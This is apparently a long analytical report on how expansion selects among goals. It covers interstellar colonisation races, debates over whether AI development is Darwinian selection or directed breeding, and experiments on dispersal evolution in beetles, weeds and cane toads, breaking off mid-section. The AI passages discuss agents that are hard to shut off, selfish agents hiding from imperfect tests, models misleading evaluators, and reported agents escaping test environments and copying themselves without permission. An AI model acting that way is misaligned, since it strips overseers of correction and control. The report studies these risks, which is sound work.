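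Dust is the plan's weak point. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain weighing about one and a half billionths of a gram hits with the force of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that about 31 probes would have to leave for one to survive the trip to the farthest galaxies. That number grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so with ten times as many dangerous grains it would be 31 to the tenth power, or several hundred trillion. They conceded that probes would then have trouble getting beyond our own small group of galaxies. Colonists would have to go back to shorter trips and slower or tougher probes, and would go through more generations. How strongly expansion selects among goals may therefore depend partly on how much dust there is between galaxies.

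Direct launches also leave one round of selection, at the start. If a launch takes so few resources, many groups could launch, and only those that want to go will be represented anywhere else. Armstrong and Sandberg suggested several groups that might want to: people who want to spread happiness, religious movements, criminals or persecuted minorities trying to escape, and governments trying to stop them by getting there first. Few of these want to expand for its own sake. A single round of selection favors groups that have some reason to leave, and almost any goal can provide one.

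### When matching a rival means burning what you came for

Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well fail against locusts, because they may expand faster by burning resources that everyone else wants to keep. A utilitarian can copy everything a paperclip maker does until it is time to make paperclips, but to copy a locust fully, it would have to burn the resources it was racing to get.

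Shulman had anticipated this, and argued that the Eudaimonians would also burn resources whenever the extra speed gained them more than they burned. Locusts would burn a whole solar system for a tiny chance of putting one more seed at the front. The two strategies therefore differ only where burning destroys more than it gains. Shulman expected such cases to become rarer as the universe filled up, because there would be fewer places left to race to, and the Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the resources of the last places they reached.

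Copying the locusts' strategy can let other agents keep pace but use up much of what they hoped to gain. In the illustrative front, burning the last fifth of each colony's resources adds about 1 percent to the front's speed, the same gain as in Carlsmith's example of burning galaxies. Colonists who kept that fifth would be 1,000 light-years behind by the far side of the galaxy. If they burned it, they would stay level but have few resources left in the territory they had passed through.

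Near the speed of light, burning more buys less. If a civilization turns a fraction *f* of its mass into probes and the rest into energy to launch them, *Space races* gives their speed as

*v* = *c* × √(1 − *f* ²)

assuming perfect conversion. Burning 90 percent of the mass gives 0.995*c*, and burning 99 percent gives 0.99995*c*. The second civilization has a tenth as much mass left as the first and is half a percent faster. Dust and radiation set limits on speed as well, and once both sides reach those limits, extra burning gains nothing.

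Launching at once isn't always the fastest plan. In one example from *Space races*, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources launches immediately and travels 200 light-years in 240 years. The weaker group would need 361 years if it did the same, but it gets there in 214 by first settling nearby stars and pooling their resources. An agent that cares about the long run might do well in such a race, though a clever agent that only wanted to spread would follow the same plan.

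### Races that everyone would rather avoid

Two patient civilizations can also waste a great deal while racing each other. The utilitarians and the paperclip makers might both burn galaxies to avoid falling behind, even though both would prefer to slow down together and have more left to use. Carlsmith calls this a negative-sum dynamic and gives Hanson's burning of the cosmic commons as a standard example. It differs from the problem of locusts because neither side gains on the other, so the race destroys resources without changing the mix of goals.

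An agreement could solve this problem, and everyone involved has a reason to want one. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make binding commitments easier. But *Space races* points out that colonists can no longer enforce a common rule once they are far apart, so they would have to settle the rules before leaving.

Carlsmith does not think such an agreement is possible with locusts, because they want the waste that others want to stop. He compares cooperating with them to cooperating with a program written to always betray its partner. An agreement to avoid an arms race has the same problem, since locusts don't regret the resources they put into weapons.

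This depends on what the locusts value. Locusts that wanted to consume as much as possible in total might accept a guaranteed share of the galaxies rather than use up resources fighting, but locusts that cared only about spreading as fast as possible would have no reason to accept. Carlsmith admitted that locusts were a slightly unfair choice of opponent, since he could pick the most awkward rival from all possible value systems. He saw some hope in this, because the process that produces real competitors may never produce locusts.

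### Other handicaps

Goals can slow agents down even if no locusts exist, and Carlsmith lists several ways. An agent with moral constraints may refuse to lie or steal while its rival does both. The most effective strategy may involve suffering or tyranny, which some agents can't accept. Agents that care about biological humans have to protect them, and humans are fragile. An agent that wants its successors to share its values must use resources to make sure they do, while an agent that doesn't care can use those resources for something else. Some values may also be easier to persuade others to adopt.

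These handicaps do not all favor bad agents, since a cruel empire may also have taboos or a weak population to guard. But selection only requires that some competitors lack the handicap, and a varied enough population will probably include some that do.

Caution may be the handicap that slows expansion most, because it takes time. In the illustrative example, a colony that stopped growing for one year at every oasis, perhaps to check that it was not making a terrible mistake, would be about 130 light-years behind after crossing the galaxy. That is nearly three times as far behind as it would be if it gave up 1 percent of its resources. Stopping for ten years at each oasis would put it about 1,300 light-years behind. Delay matters more because each year of it adds a full year to the generation, while holding back resources shortens the hop only a little.

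With direct launches, agents could do their thinking once, before leaving. If nobody else is racing, they would lose almost nothing by taking the time to do so. Ord calculated that each year of delay puts only about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe out of range, so waiting would be worthwhile if it improved the result by even that much. *Space races* adds that on a trip of a billion light-years, it is worth waiting a year to go faster by about one part in a billion.

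This changes if there is a rival. If both sides have equally fast probes and one leaves a year earlier, it arrives everywhere a year earlier. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought that a rush to launch could hurt agents who want to reflect, and that this was about as serious a problem as locusts. Such a rush seems more likely in practice than locusts, since it requires only that some people be in more of a hurry than others.

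### Who holds the territory behind the front

Hanson also considered what the race would leave behind if every colonist cared only about the edge. The region far behind the edge would contain failed seeds, abandoned colonies and oases stripped of their best resources. He compared this to land where a wildfire has burned the kindling but left the tree trunks standing.

Hanson did not expect the region to stay empty. A launch may not use up everything in a colony, and some colonists could stop trying to stay at the edge and settle with what was left. As the payload table shows, leaving a tiny remnant barely slows the front. If a remnant of one millionth grew by 1 percent a year on the slower-burning resources, it would be as large as the original colony in about 1,400 years. Settlers would need to stay at only a few oases, because they could later send seeds to the empty ones around them.

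If the first settlers can hold an oasis indefinitely, each type of colonist's territory is proportional to its share of the front multiplied by the fraction of the oases it reaches where it leaves settlers. Suppose locusts make up 90 percent of the front but leave settlers at only one oasis in a hundred, while Eudaimonians make up 10 percent and leave settlers at every oasis. Before anyone spreads into the empty oases, the Eudaimonians would hold about 92 percent of the settled ones. They would also have an advantage in settling the empty oases, since they would already be close to most of them.

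Hanson expected the race to select only weakly against leaving settlers behind. What settlers do would therefore depend on chance variation in colonists' behavior, and could be "somewhat arbitrary". Shulman's patient colonists are consistent with this, though they have to stay close enough to the front to reach oases before others strip or occupy them.

The example favors the Eudaimonians by assuming that locusts care only about the edge. Agents that value having as many copies as possible would also leave settlers behind, and would fill the interior as eagerly as they had raced for the edge. Selection at the edge would not remove them, and their descendants might spread farther once they were there.

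### Whether settlers can defend what they hold

All of this depends on whether settlers can keep their territory. Hanson assumed they could, because sending a seed between stars takes so many resources that even a moderately developed colony could defend itself with far fewer than an invader would need. Hanson was less sure about long-range weapons, which might take few enough resources to make destroying a colony practical but would not let the attacker use what the colony had.

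*Space races* also assumes that settlers can keep what they claim, but for a different reason. Defenders who can turn matter into energy could destroy their own resources before an invader captured them, so the invader would use up resources on the attack and gain nothing. This should deter anyone who wants the resources for later use. The paper makes an exception for invaders with other goals, which might include some locusts. A threat to burn the resources wouldn't deter locusts that wanted to see them consumed. Settlers who had built a world full of happy lives might also struggle to convince anyone that they would destroy it.

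One reader raised this problem with Shulman, suggesting that colonists might have to put everything they had into attack and defense just to survive. Shulman answered that the distances between stars are very large, and that settlers who felt threatened could at least use their resources quickly. But doing so could lose much of the resources' value. *Space races* cites an estimate that resources may be worth up to 10³⁰ times more if their owners wait for the far future to use them. Agents with the most patient goals would therefore have the most to lose from living next to a threat.

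Carlsmith said that people often tell him they are confident that defense has the advantage in space, which seemed to surprise him. The commenter on his talk put the chance of this at about 80 percent, and estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would therefore lose about 20 percent of the future's expected value. Both numbers are guesses, and the loss estimate overlooks that a strong defense protects only oases that someone has already settled. If locusts are faster, they can take the unclaimed ones without attacking anybody, and a strong defense would then protect their holdings too.

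The threat to settlers from distant enemies would eventually end. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have carried groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can cross between them. After that, only neighbors in the same group could attack, and our group has 55 galaxies.

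## Whether AI growth in markets and networks is blind selection or breeding

People usually decide which AI agents multiply on Earth, whereas nobody in Hanson's model decides which colonists may launch seeds. A company releases a model, customers pay to run copies of it, and the company can withdraw it. This control may or may not be enough to keep competition from favoring agents that spread as much as they can.

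### Why competition might favor selfish agents

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI development already meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Users adapt agents to different tasks, which creates variation. Developers build new agents from old ones or imitate successful rivals, so traits carry forward. Some agents also spread more because more people adopt them. A generation could take minutes instead of decades, so he expected selection to change AI agents far faster than it changes animals.

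Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. If one company tells its agents never to break the law and another tells its agents not to get caught, the second company's agents have more options and will do better whenever breaking the law gives an advantage. Agents that are hard to switch off will also outlast those that are easy to switch off. Hendrycks expected the same pressure on armed forces. Commanders who face certain defeat without autonomous weapons may accept what they see as a 10 percent chance of losing control of them.

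Animals sometimes help one another, mainly when they are related or can expect a favor in return. Hendrycks doubted that either reason would protect people, because they are not related to AI agents and would have little to offer agents much more capable than themselves.

This is an economic version of Carlsmith's point about handicaps, in which agents with scruples lose to agents without them. It is a reason to expect selection against constraints, but not selection for values that maximize spreading. An agent that breaks the law to sell more insurance may have no interest in multiplying; its owner runs more copies because it sells insurance.

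### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), reply that a process can meet Lewontin's conditions and still produce docile agents. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how accurately individuals copy themselves, whether only some parts or members of a group reproduce, whether small changes in a trait make small differences to success, and how much success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because some spread faster than others, but their copies don't vary, so nothing new evolves.

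AI development differs from the clearest biological cases in several ways. After cells have repaired their copying errors, DNA typically changes by no more than about one letter in 10 billion per generation. In AI, new variants could come from copying errors, designers' edits or automated trial and error, and Boudry and Friederich point out that Hendrycks does not say which would matter most. Traits also pass between lineages when a company borrows a rival's technique, which mixes the lineages and weakens selection on any one of them. Engineers can also redesign a whole system at once, while organisms mostly change in small steps.

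Boudry and Friederich put most weight on whether someone with foresight directs the process, especially by choosing which variants survive. Even if variants arise at random, a breeder who keeps only the tame ones will get tame animals. People bred many kinds of dog this way, by killing dogs that attacked people or keeping those dogs from breeding. Such breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions and produces something close to the opposite of selfishness.

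Boudry and Friederich test for domestication by asking who controls reproduction. House cats only partly pass, because most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich thought AI systems passed, since people decided which ones to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed with other models outside human control. Hendrycks had treated the difference between natural and artificial selection as having little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but argue that it determines which traits are favored.

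They do not claim that directed breeding makes AI safe. An army that kept only its most lethal systems would be breeding dangerous AI while fully controlling its reproduction. Similarly, if the people in charge want agents that spread aggressively, breeding can produce them faster than blind selection would.

### What companies breed for

Boudry and Friederich argue that competition need not erode safety if customers, regulators and courts reward safe behavior. They use nuclear power and airlines as examples. Competition among airlines has made flying safer, because passengers care about safety and airlines that neglect it lose business. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

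They concede that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor. A general-purpose system can cause harm in too many ways for regulators to list in advance, and even its designers don't fully understand how it works. But they note that for most of history, breeders didn't fully understand what they were breeding either. People who knew nothing about DNA sometimes bred a poisonous potato, but they still chose what to plant.

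The airline example works well because passengers are on the plane, so they have their own reason to want it to be safe. Someone who uses an AI agent may benefit when it takes computing power or customers from strangers, and then has little reason to prefer a tamer one. Safety would therefore have to depend more on regulation and liability than it does in aviation.

Companies also want their agents to spread widely, because they earn more when people run more copies. But an agent can spread without wanting to. Humans and their livestock make up more than 96 percent of the mass of mammals, according to Boudry and Friederich. Cattle account for part of that share because people found them useful and wanted more of them, and people bred them to be docile.

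Drexler, in *The Resource Frame* (2026), expects AI to develop in a similar way. Developers keep whatever performs well on tasks people care about, and they don't train systems for their own survival. Drexler worries more about AI that is too good at giving people what they seem to want, much as social media algorithms built to hold attention have fed addiction and polarization. Such a market could fill with ingratiating agents that have no goal of multiplying.

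### Evolvable AI

Müller and colleagues took a less reassuring view in *PNAS* in April 2026. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios closely match directed breeding and blind selection. They argue that in the ecosystem scenario, selfish copying reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

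Tierra is a digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody chooses which programs multiply. According to Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), Tierra has produced parasites, parasites of those parasites, and arms races between them. This is good evidence that blind selection can produce selfish behavior in software without any intelligence, but Tierra's programs live in a closed environment where they only have to copy themselves. An AI agent in a market also has to do something that people will pay for.

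Müller and colleagues think AI development is moving toward the ecosystem scenario. Their most advanced example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, uses a language model to produce a modified version, and tests that version on programming tasks. Because the agents are programs, an agent that gets better at coding can also get better at improving agents.

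Boudry points out that people chose the tests, which consist of fixing software bugs and solving coding challenges. An agent has descendants largely because it scores well on them, so this is still directed breeding. That seems right, and the tests also don't reward an agent for spreading to other computers. But people judge the agents by their scores, so they could also end up breeding agents that score well without doing the work properly.

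### Intelligence and control

Müller and colleagues have a more basic objection to the comparison with domestic animals, which is that developers select AI for cognitive ability, and this might help it escape. Breeders selected for fur, milk or larger ears of corn, none of which helps an animal or plant escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that an organism can manipulate another without being more intelligent than it, as the rabies virus does to mammals.

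Boudry answers that people have been making chess programs stronger for decades, and programs far better than any grandmaster are no harder to control. On this view, a desire for dominance has to come from either deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example shows that ability does not produce desire, but a chess program can only choose moves. An agent that writes software and operates computers could use the same skills to get around the controls on it. Blind selection can also start without desire, because an agent that copied itself due to a badly worded instruction would multiply just as well as one that wanted to.

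Müller and colleagues also argue that any imperfect control selects for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Whether this makes selfish agents more common depends on what happens between tests. Suppose, for illustration, that out of 100,000 candidate agents, 1,000 are openly selfish and another 100 are selfish but hide it. If testing removes 99 percent of the openly selfish agents and half of the hidden ones, 10 and 50 remain. Selfish agents fall from 1.1 percent of the population to about 0.06 percent, but hidden ones now make up most of those left.

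Another round of testing would halve the hidden group again unless its members had multiplied faster than the docile agents in the meantime. To grow as a share of the population, they would have to leave more than twice as many copies as the docile agents between tests, or more than ten times as many if the tests caught 90 percent of them. That could happen if they could copy themselves freely, but it's much less likely if people control all the copying. So imperfect tests are much more dangerous when agents can reproduce without human control.

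### Many breeders

Control over copying is weakest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, modify and run. In passages Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues say users, hobbyists and competitors all shape which of these models succeed. To them, this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". They add that selection continues after release. A company may breed for docility, but a platform may then favor agents that hold attention or go viral, and criminals may choose those best at attacking other systems.

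Boudry replies that breeding normally involves many breeders. Thousands of people, often without any plan, produced the crops and dog breeds of medieval Europe. Their different tastes led to different breeds, so having many selectors should make it less likely that all AI will turn out selfish. If criminals breed an AI for attacks, the harm comes from the criminals' aims, just as the harm from addictive cigarettes comes from tobacco companies' pursuit of profit.

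The diversity of breeders is a good answer to the claim that open-weight models will all converge on one kind of goal, because it affects what most agents are like. It's less reassuring about a single variant that could spread without further help, because that risk depends on the few most careless or malicious developers. If one developer in ten thousand released such a variant, the good sense of the others would not stop it from copying itself.

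Selection for virality also falls between breeding and blind selection. A platform might automatically promote the agents people share most, without anyone examining the agents. People set the rule, but it rewards agents for spreading, whatever the reason they spread. Darwin's "unconscious selection", which Boudry and Friederich recall, is a similar middle ground, in which people change a breed by favoring certain animals without intending to change it.

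### The exchange in July 2026

In July 2026, *PNAS* published a letter from Boudry and a reply from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. Boudry argued that the three had overstated how close AI was to a dangerous Darwinian regime. Boudry then answered their reply in *What Does AI Want?*

In the reply, Müller and colleagues appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They wrote that if society could collapse, policy should address the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objected that excessive caution also does harm, citing opposition to nuclear power and the suspension of AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine. He allowed that a narrower principle might apply to catastrophic and irreversible risks. This part of the dispute is about how to act under uncertainty, not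 whether selection is already making AI more expansionist.

They also argued that people will judge complex AI systems by their behavior, and that behavioral tests can miss rare, catastrophic failures. Boudry answered, correctly, that breeders have always worked this way, but copying makes rare failures more important. If an agent does something disastrous once in a million runs, a test of 10,000 runs has a 99 percent chance of missing it. Once people have run copies of the agent many millions of times, the failure will probably have happened. A farmer who misses a defect in a new potato could lose a crop, but if an agent's rare failure is to copy itself, that failure could start a population.

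They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deceptive AI could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire further abilities, including replication. Boudry thinks current language models only appear deceptive, because they imitate human writing. In biology, deception evolves when deceivers leave more descendants, but Boudry argues that whether a deployed model deceives anyone has no effect on its future spread.

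That may hold for a single running copy, which disappears when its task ends, but it is less convincing for a version of a model. If a version misleads its evaluators and passes a test it should have failed, its developers may release it and build the next version from it. Selection can act on deception even if the model is only imitating it. Boudry's stronger argument, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, is that AI companies respond to deception by retraining their models, so deception lowers a model's chances when they detect it.

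When discussing how soon the danger might arrive, Müller and colleagues pointed to AI systems that had already copied themselves without permission. They accepted that this ability had not evolved, but said it made uncontrolled evolution possible. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported in December. An escaped agent still has to find computers to run on, make copies that vary, and keep people from shutting down all the copies before it can start an evolving population.

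Müller and colleagues had also warned of a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID virus came from a line that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, while people have controlled AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread the comparison. They meant that experts knew beforehand how such a disease could emerge, and that stricter regulation could have reduced the danger. Boudry doubted that anyone had known all the ways it could emerge, and expected feral AI to be just as hard to predict.

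The two sides agree more than their exchange might suggest. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and wrote in the earlier essay that an accidental or malicious release seemed likely at some point. He does not expect a catastrophe, because defenders have kept up with computer viruses for decades and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The comparison with parasites is reassuring only while AI agents depend on people, for instance to make chips and run power stations. Agents that did not need people would have less to lose by harming them.

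### When AI directs its own evolution

If humans lost control of AI, selection would not necessarily become blind. Boudry and Friederich suggest that advanced AI might plan its own development, choosing which features to keep or remove. It would have little reason to rely on trial and error. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* uses the term "agent-directed evolution" for a related process in which AI agents decide how to divide effort in the search for improvements.

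Foresight of this kind could protect an agent's goals within a single line of descendants, but it would not stop selection among separate lines. Suppose one AI redesigns itself to spread faster, while another redesigns itself to understand mathematics. Although both planned their own evolution, the first will tend to take more of any resources open to both. A single AI in charge, or a binding agreement among several AIs, would prevent this contest.

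The same holds for companies today. Each may breed its agents carefully and still be outcompeted by a reckless rival. This is the strongest argument for Hendrycks's view, but few companies train leading models, and luck or a change in the law could easily outweigh selection among so few.

### Whether a growing market has a front

Neither side in the *PNAS* exchange asks whether a growing market resembles the front of a biological invasion. The comparison that follows is this report's own analysis, not a published finding. In nature, small advantages can build up at an invasion front because few individuals arrive there from the core.

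Most commercial AI doesn't grow like this. When a company enters a new market, it makes more copies from one central set of weights. An agent that does unusually well there isn't itself copied, because the next customer gets a fresh copy of the standard model. Biologists do something similar in experiments where they shuffle individuals between the front and core of the expanding population to stop spatial sorting.

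A simple model that population geneticists use for islands near a mainland shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a variant at the edge leaves a fraction *s* more copies per round than the standard agent does, and a fraction *m* of new agents there come from central weights that lack the variant. The variant can persist only if

(1 − *m*)(1 + *s*) > 1

If its advantage is 10 percent, its share of the agents at the edge eventually settles at the following levels.

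| New agents that come from the center | Eventual share of the variant |
|---|---|
| None | 100 percent |
| 1 percent | 89 percent |
| 5 percent | 45 percent |
| 10 percent | 0 |

A variant with a 10 percent advantage therefore disappears if more than about one in eleven new agents comes from the center, and in most commercial markets nearly all new agents do. A variant that could make ten copies in the time the standard agent made one would persist unless at least 90 percent of new agents came from the center.

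Agents' success at the edge can still change agents at the center if the company trains its next model on what worked. Drexler describes "fleet learning", in which many running copies pool their experience and all receive the same update. Useful ideas also pass between companies through publications and shared code, whereas bats could not inherit birds' wings. A trait that helps agents enter new markets could spread through the whole population in these ways. But it would spread because developers adopted it, and agents at the edge would be no more expansionist than agents elsewhere.

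Open-weight models come closer to having an expansion front. Someone can download a model, modify it for a new use and publish the result, and others can build on that version without returning to the original. Data on families of open-weight models show how traits pass from one version to the next. People still choose what to copy at each step, but no central owner can replace every descendant with the standard version.

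Agents that copied themselves without permission would come closest to blind selection. Each new copy would come from an agent already running, and could inherit any changes that agent had made to its own instructions or memory. But distance matters little on a computer network, so selection would depend more on how quickly agents find machines and copy themselves than on how far they have traveled.

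| Kind of growth | Source of new copies | Whether changes at the edge carry forward | Who decides what to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of a company's model | Central weights | Only if the company adopts them | The company and its customers |
| Modified open-weight models | Any published version | Yes, if someone builds on that version | Many developers and users |
| Agents that copy themselves without permission | Agents already running | Yes, if the copies inherit them | The agents, or no one |

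Hardware limits the last kind of growth. The forum post *The Next Ecology* estimates that running a leading model takes roughly a million dollars' worth of chips, so a stolen copy would have trouble finding somewhere to run. In Hanson's terms, there are few oases, and all of them have owners. The post describes capable open-weight models as a more likely threat because nobody has to steal their weights. Cheaper chips or smaller models would give copies more places to run.

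Regulators would need more precise criteria than the words "breeder" and "ecosystem" to tell when a system is moving from one kind of growth to another. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose asking whether a system can "become a lineage". They would check whether it can copy itself without help, whether changes to it persist and pass on, whether it can produce variation, what selection pressures it faces, and whether it can access the outside world through tools such as browsers or cloud accounts. The Darwin Gödel Machine has inheritance, variation and selection, but its agents do not reproduce on their own in the wild. An open-weight agent that could rewrite its own instructions and use the money it earned to rent computers and start new copies would meet all five criteria.

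## How strongly living populations evolve to disperse at their fronts

Biologists have followed cane toads in the wild through about 70 generations of spread, and beetles and plants in the laboratory through six to ten. Their results suggest roughly how fast a lineage changes once it can expand, and what can limit that change.

### The arithmetic of spatial sorting

Phillips and Perkins (2019), in *Spatial sorting as the spatial analogue of natural selection*, reduced the process to a model simple enough to work through by hand. The habitat is a row of sites, and all the organisms start in the first. In each generation they breed, some die, and some of the survivors move one site forward. The model tracks only the foremost site, which was empty a generation earlier, so it doesn't count organisms that stay put or turn back, no matter how long they live or how well they breed.

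Each type of organism has two numbers. *V* is the probability that an individual moves on to the next site, and *W* is the number of surviving offspring per individual. If type 1 makes up a share *p* of the front now, its share in the next generation is

*p*′ = *V*₁*W*₁*p* / (*V*₁*W*₁*p* + *V*₂*W*₂(1 − *p*))

This is the textbook equation for natural selection in asexual organisms, with *VW* in place of *W*. Equivalently, the ratio of type 1 to type 2 individuals at the front is multiplied by *V*₁*W*₁/(*V*₂*W*₂) each generation.

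If a fast type reaches the next site with probability 0.6 and a slow type with probability 0.5, and both leave equally many offspring, the ratio of fast to slow at the front grows 1.2-fold per generation. A fast type that starts at 1 percent of the front makes up half of it after about 25 generations and 99 percent after about 50, though the slow type may still be thriving farther back.

Because *V* and *W* multiply, a type can make up for low fertility by moving more. The table shows what happens if the fast type in this example leaves fewer offspring than the slow one.

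| Offspring of the fast type | Change in the ratio per generation | Time from 1 percent to half of the front |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the slow type | × 1.2 | 25 generations |
| 10 percent fewer | × 1.08 | 60 generations |
| One-sixth fewer | × 1 | Never (it stays at 1 percent) |
| 20 percent fewer | × 0.96 | Never (it disappears) |

Sorting can therefore leave a front population worse at surviving and breeding than the one it came from. In one of Phillips and Perkins's examples, carriers of a gene variant always move on but leave one offspring each, while the others leave 1.4 and move on only half the time. The variant takes over the front because the number of offspring times the chance of moving on is 1 for carriers and 0.7 for the others. Sorting lowers fertility at a front only where the gain in movement outweighs the loss, but chance can lower it without such a gain, through expansion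 load.

A standard formula for the speed of a spreading population is 2√(*rD*), where *r* is its growth rate and *D* measures how widely individuals scatter. Phillips and Perkins noted that *W* and *V* roughly correspond to *r* and *D*, which suggests that a front selects for whatever makes it advance faster. Hanson reached a similar conclusion about interstellar colonists by asking which choices could last at the edge.

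Sorting works this simply only while the ground ahead is empty, because migrants that arrive at an occupied site mix with the residents. Suppose both types in the example leave two offspring, the fast type is still rare, and all the residents are slow. The fast type then gains from the move only if the residents number less than a fifth of the population the migrants came from. Away from a front, sorting is usually too brief to notice.

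### Experiments that prevent sorting

A wild invasion can speed up because it reaches better habitat, so acceleration alone doesn't show that the population has evolved. To isolate the effect of evolution, three teams ran experiments comparing populations that could evolve as they spread with populations that spread under the same conditions but could not evolve.

In *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, Ochocki and Miller (2017) let bean beetles spread along rows of Petri dishes joined by short tubes, with seven black-eyed peas in each dish and fifty beetles to start each row. Once every 30-day generation, the adults had two hours to move. In nine rows, they bred wherever they ended up. In nine others, the researchers pooled all the beetles after they had moved and put them back at random, keeping the number of males and females in each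 dish the same. The shuffled rows had equally sparse fronts, but the beetles at those fronts were no better at traveling than the rest.

After ten generations, Ochocki and Miller raised descendants of the leading beetles from both groups under identical conditions. Females from the unshuffled rows moved farther on average, and their males were more likely to make very long trips. The two groups reproduced at the same rate, so those rows' faster spread came from movement rather than fertility.

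Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne (2017), in *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, used a similar shuffling method on flour beetles in 60 small landscapes. Beetles descended from the front dispersed 92 percent more than those from the core of the same populations. Front beetles also dispersed 35 percent more than shuffled beetles, though the margin of error just includes zero. Their growth rate was 9.9 percent lower than that of the shuffled beetles. With these measurements, the speed formula gives a speed gain of at most 13 percent, and the actual gain was about half that.

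Williams, Kendall and Levine (2016), in *Rapid evolution accelerates plant population spread in fragmented experimental landscapes*, studied *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small weed that nearly always fertilizes itself, so its offspring are effectively clones. They sowed 14 genotypes in equal numbers at one end of each row of pots. To prevent evolution in some rows, they replaced each generation's seedlings with plants drawn at random from the original mix. Some rows were continuous, and others had gaps up to 12 times the average distance a seed travels.

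| Population | Generations | Effect of evolution on spread | Effect on variation between replicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean beetles | 10 | 8.9 percent farther | 41 times the variance in speed |
| Flour beetles | 8 | 6 percent faster | Almost twice the variance in distance |
| *Arabidopsis*, continuous rows | 6 | 11 percent farther | Less variation |
| *Arabidopsis*, widest gaps | 6 | Three times as far | Less variation |

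In continuous habitat the gains were modest, and the 11 percent gain for *Arabidopsis* was only marginally significant. Yet the mix of genotypes at the front of the continuous rows changed about as much as it did in the rows with gaps. One type can take over a front without making it advance much faster, so the speed of an expansion is a poor measure of how much selection is occurring.

The gaps made a large difference. Populations that could not evolve slowed down as the gaps widened, but evolving populations did not. Wider gaps led to taller plants that dispersed some of their seeds farther. Competitive ability also rose in all the rows, and it probably mattered more where there were gaps. Plants crowd together at the edge of a gap before any seed crosses it, so those that produce more seeds in a crowd have more chances to get across. Interstellar space also has wide gaps, so this may be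 the more relevant result for Hanson's colonists, though it comes from 14 genotypes of one weed.

The experiments gave conflicting results on whether evolution makes spread more predictable. It made spread less predictable in the bean beetles, and the two slowest of all 18 populations were ones that had been free to sort. One or two beetles often founded the next dish, and Ochocki and Miller suspected that gene surfing had carried poor dispersers forward in some rows. They suggested that *Arabidopsis* behaved differently because it doesn't mix genes, so the fastest lineage can take over. Agents that copy themselves are more like *Arabidopsis* in this respect. But luck had some effect in *Arabidopsis* too, since genotypes that got ahead by chance in continuous rows tended to stay ahead.

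### Cane toads in Australia

Pest controllers released cane toads in northeastern Queensland in 1935. According to *Constructing an Invasion Machine*, the toads spread 1 to 15 kilometers a year in the following decades and now spread 55 to 60. Phillips and Perkins put the increase at fivefold over 70 generations and attribute part of it to evolved changes in dispersal.

*Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads (Rhinella marina)* (Shine, Alford and colleagues, 2021) combined 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 toads. Across tropical Australia, the distance a toad traveled per day rose from about 20 meters to about 200. Earlier comparisons within Australia could not rule out that toads in long-settled areas had slowed down while those at the front stayed the same. Toads tracked in French Guiana, where the species is native, are about as sedentary as those in long-settled parts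 of Australia, which largely rules out that explanation.

The change probably began when toads stopped returning to the same shelter each day, and longer nightly journeys came later. Toads everywhere can travel far when conditions suit them. In most populations only some toads do so, and only some of the time, whereas at the tropical front they all do whenever they can.

Conditions at the front differ from those in the core, which makes toads from the two areas harder to compare. *Is the behavioural divergence between range-core and range-edge populations of cane toads* describes an invasion that runs from wet tropical country into a seasonally dry monsoon climate, and temperature and moisture strongly affect how amphibians develop. The best evidence that toads inherit the difference comes from animals raised in captivity. In *The accelerating anuran*, toads from the front and the core still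 differed in build and movement after growing up under the same conditions. This makes it hard to attribute the whole difference to climate. However, we can't observe how fast the invasion would have gone without sorting, because nobody can rerun it.

The toads' fivefold increase in speed over 70 generations compounds to about 2.3 percent per generation. At that rate, speed doubles about every 30 generations, which for toads takes over three decades. If the bean beetles' advantage built up steadily, their speed rose by a little under 2 percent per generation. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the small effects in the laboratory and the large one in Australia could be the same process running for different lengths of time.

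### Farmers in Quebec

The best human evidence concerns fertility. *Deep human genealogies reveal a selective advantage* (Moreau, Bhérer and colleagues, 2011) uses the genealogies of more than a million people to reconstruct the settlement of a region northeast of Quebec City between 1686 and 1960. Most of today's population around Saguenay and Lac-Saint-Jean descends from people who lived on or near the advancing edge of that settlement.

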